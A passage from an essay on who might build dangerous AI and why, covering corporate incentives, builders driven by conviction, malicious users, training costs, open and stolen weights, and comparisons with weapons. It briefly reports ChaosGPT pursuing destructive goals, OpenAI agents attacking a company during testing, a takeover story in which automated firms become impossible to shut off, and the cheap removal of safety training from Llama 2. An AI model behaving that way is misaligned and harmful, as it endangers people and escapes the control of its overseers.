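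A company can expect to profit from releasing a dangerous AI even if a catastrophe would destroy it, because it cannot lose more than it owns. This weakens the best objection, which is that companies have a great deal to lose and the threat of lawsuits should make them careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company worth $1 trillion can gain $50 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $1 trillion, but the company's own expected loss is only 1 percent of its $1 trillion value, or $10 billion, so its shareholders can expect to gain from the release.

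The calculation leaves out competitors and the executives' own wish to survive, which would presumably matter to them even if the shares were likely to rise. If an executive believes that another company will release a similar model next month, he will expect holding back to cost the full $50 billion and remove little of the danger. His decision will then depend more on his beliefs about the size of the risk and about his rivals than on the law.

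### Builders acting on conviction or curiosity

Some people build AI because they believe somebody more careless will otherwise do it, which was Altman's argument to Musk in 2015. Warnings that AI is dangerous, which would normally give people a reason to stop, give these builders a reason to hurry. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several very power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

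Curiosity is an older motive. Nielsen quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who said "the glitter of nuclear weapons" was irresistible to a scientist and created an illusion of unlimited power. Nielsen feels a similar urge to prove that terribly destructive inventions are possible, but thinks scientists should resist it. Bengio describes another motive, the wish to create something in our own image, with emotions and perhaps consciousness. He thinks this wish is especially dangerous because it tempts people to give machines a survival instinct. LeCun expected sensible engineers to leave that instinct out.

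*Unethical Research* (2016) lists who might deliberately make a malevolent AI. Two of the groups are unexpected: people who deny that AI is risky and ignore every precaution to prove their point, and unethical safety researchers who create problems to secure funding. Prosecutors suspected Bruce Ivins of a similar motive in the anthrax attacks, though they never had to prove it in court. There is no comparable case in AI, and researchers do have legitimate reasons to build flawed models for study.

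However, enthusiasts can rarely pay for what they want to build. Von Braun needed the German army's money, and OpenAI's founders needed Microsoft's within a few years. In a field this expensive, conviction and curiosity influence who takes the job and the direction of the work more than whether it happens. The same convictions can lead to restraint, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model.

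It is harder to say what would make a builder of this kind stop. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb. A builder racing several companies and at least one foreign country is unlikely to learn that all of them have given up.

### A malicious individual or group

Bengio's simplest route to disaster starts with what he calls "genocidal humans". If someone discovers how to make an AI that can cause a catastrophe, and the method becomes public and cheap to follow, only one person has to want to use it. Few people want to kill on that scale, and those who do currently lack the means. Bengio contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which require huge amounts of capital and expertise and destroy only one city or region each.

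Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) sets out the hypothesis that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain some capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom describes today's world as one in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals from breaking the law, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have all kinds of motives. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

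His best-known thought experiment asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Nielsen calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The energy is cheap, and bombs are expensive mainly because the material is hard to obtain. Nobody in 1930 could have known it would be so hard, and there is no guarantee that every later invention will have a similar obstacle.

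Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on the apocalyptic residual, because he also describes vulnerabilities that need no murderous individual. In one, powerful states can devastate each other and have an incentive to strike first. In another, a great many people each gain from doing a little damage, and the combined damage is ruinous. These vulnerabilities resemble the dangers from competing states and companies.

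The clearest evidence that somebody would try to build a dangerous AI is ChaosGPT, though its creator was probably joking. Auto-GPT was a free program that let OpenAI's models set themselves tasks. In April 2023, only a few days after its release, an anonymous user gave it goals that included destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. It searched the internet for powerful bombs, failed to recruit another AI model, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. It harmed nobody.

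This user built very little, because OpenAI had already trained the model and other people had written the program. A malicious group in the near future would very likely also choose the goal for a system that a company had built for customers. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists and still failed with biological weapons, so a similar group probably could not train a frontier model from scratch.

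LeCun also argues that a machine designed only to stop a dangerous AI would beat it every time if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. That may hold for some cyberattacks. The argument is less convincing when an attacker needs to find only one weakness and the defender has to protect everything, or when the attacker spreads a disease and the defender has to make and distribute a vaccine.

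### A few likely builders or many unlikely ones

Only a handful of companies and governments can build the most capable AI, but each has strong reasons to do so. If the cost fell far enough, a great many people could build it, though almost none of them would want to cause a catastrophe. The following invented figures illustrate how the two situations compare.

| | Few able, each fairly likely | Many able, each very unlikely |
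|---|---|---|
| Actors able to build a dangerous AI | 5 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that each one does | 30 percent | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of builders | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1 |
| Chance of at least one, if they decide independently | 83 percent | 63 percent |

The expected number of builders is similar in the two cases, but they call for different remedies. If an agreement reduced each of the five actors' chance of building a dangerous AI from 30 to 10 percent, the expected number would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. No agreement could include a million people, so somebody would have to keep the means away from them or find a defence.

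The bottom row of the table is the least realistic, because the five would be watching each other, so their decisions would be linked. In the extreme case, either all of them build or none does, and the chance that at least one builds falls to 30 percent, while the expected number of builders remains 1.5. A race makes an outcome close to this more likely. If the others were building only to keep up, persuading the leader to stop might achieve much more than a fifth of what stopping all five would.

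Who could build a dangerous AI depends on training costs, which are rising for the newest models but falling for any given level of performance. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, which keeps the number of leading builders small. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million four years later, even if chips became no cheaper. So even if only a few companies could afford to train the newest models, a capability that is dangerous in anyone's hands would spread to builders with less money a few years after a large company first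 achieved it.

Open-weight models shorten the delay. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. A company that publishes them cannot take them back, and users can remove many of the safeguards. In 2023 Gade and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Publishing weights also has benefits. It lets outsiders study a model, and it prevents a few companies from controlling all AI. Such concentrated control is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup.

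Theft can spread a model's weights as open release does, but without the benefits of openness. Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to help protect the weights of the most advanced models and to track AI chips as they track bomb materials. A thief still needs many chips to run a very large model at scale, so theft probably helps a hostile government more than an individual.

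### How far the comparison with weapons goes

Hendrycks and colleagues think that nuclear, chemical and biological technology is a better comparison for AI than electricity or the printing press. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are scarce and hard to make, and a few states can control who gets them. They also compare spending on the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 percent of American economic output, with investment in AI training, which has doubled every year for nearly a decade.

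The comparison with nuclear weapons works fairly well for a state that orders an AI weapon, but it fails in two ways for AI that its makers cannot control. First, few besides governments want highly enriched uranium, whereas hospitals, banks and schoolchildren use AI, so a government that restricts it meets resistance from millions of customers. Second, a bomb stays in storage until somebody decides to use it, so governments have put most of their effort into controlling that decision, as Truman did after Nagasaki. But OpenAI's agents attacked another company while OpenAI was still testing them, so a rule about who may use the finished product would have come too late to prevent the attack.

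The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks that forecasts of AI disaster often leave out society. His August 2026 critique focuses on two scenarios. Kasirzadeh (2025) describes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and unemployment, that add up until society collapses. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) expect people to lose influence gradually as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, as though people would watch this happen without organising against it.

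A similar criticism applies to one of Critch and Russell's stories. Companies hand management to AI because companies that refuse go out of business, until a network of automated firms supplies itself and uses up the resources people need to live. By the time people agree to stop the network, they depend on it too much to switch it off. The story mentions no strikes, elections or riots, and open conflict with the firms appears only as one of its possible endings. It does explain why opposition might fail, since the firms make everybody richer for years, which would leave people less angry than the supporters of many successful protest movements have been.

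Jedlička's critique is less damaging to the simpler claim that a company or a state will build something dangerous before the public reacts. He uses historical comparisons only to suggest what could happen and does not estimate how often opposition succeeds. Public alarm over leaded petrol in 1924 stopped sales for less than two years.

He expects the anticipation of very powerful AI to cause serious upheaval whether or not such AI arrives, and he also doesn't argue that public reactions will make AI safe. People respond to what they believe about a technology, and the response can make the belief come true, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An arms race can begin in the same way. The German army's rocket officers warned of a missile race that did not exist, and got the money for the V-2. If American and Chinese leaders were each convinced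 that the other was about to build a decisive AI weapon, either could start a programme to build one, even if both were mistaken.
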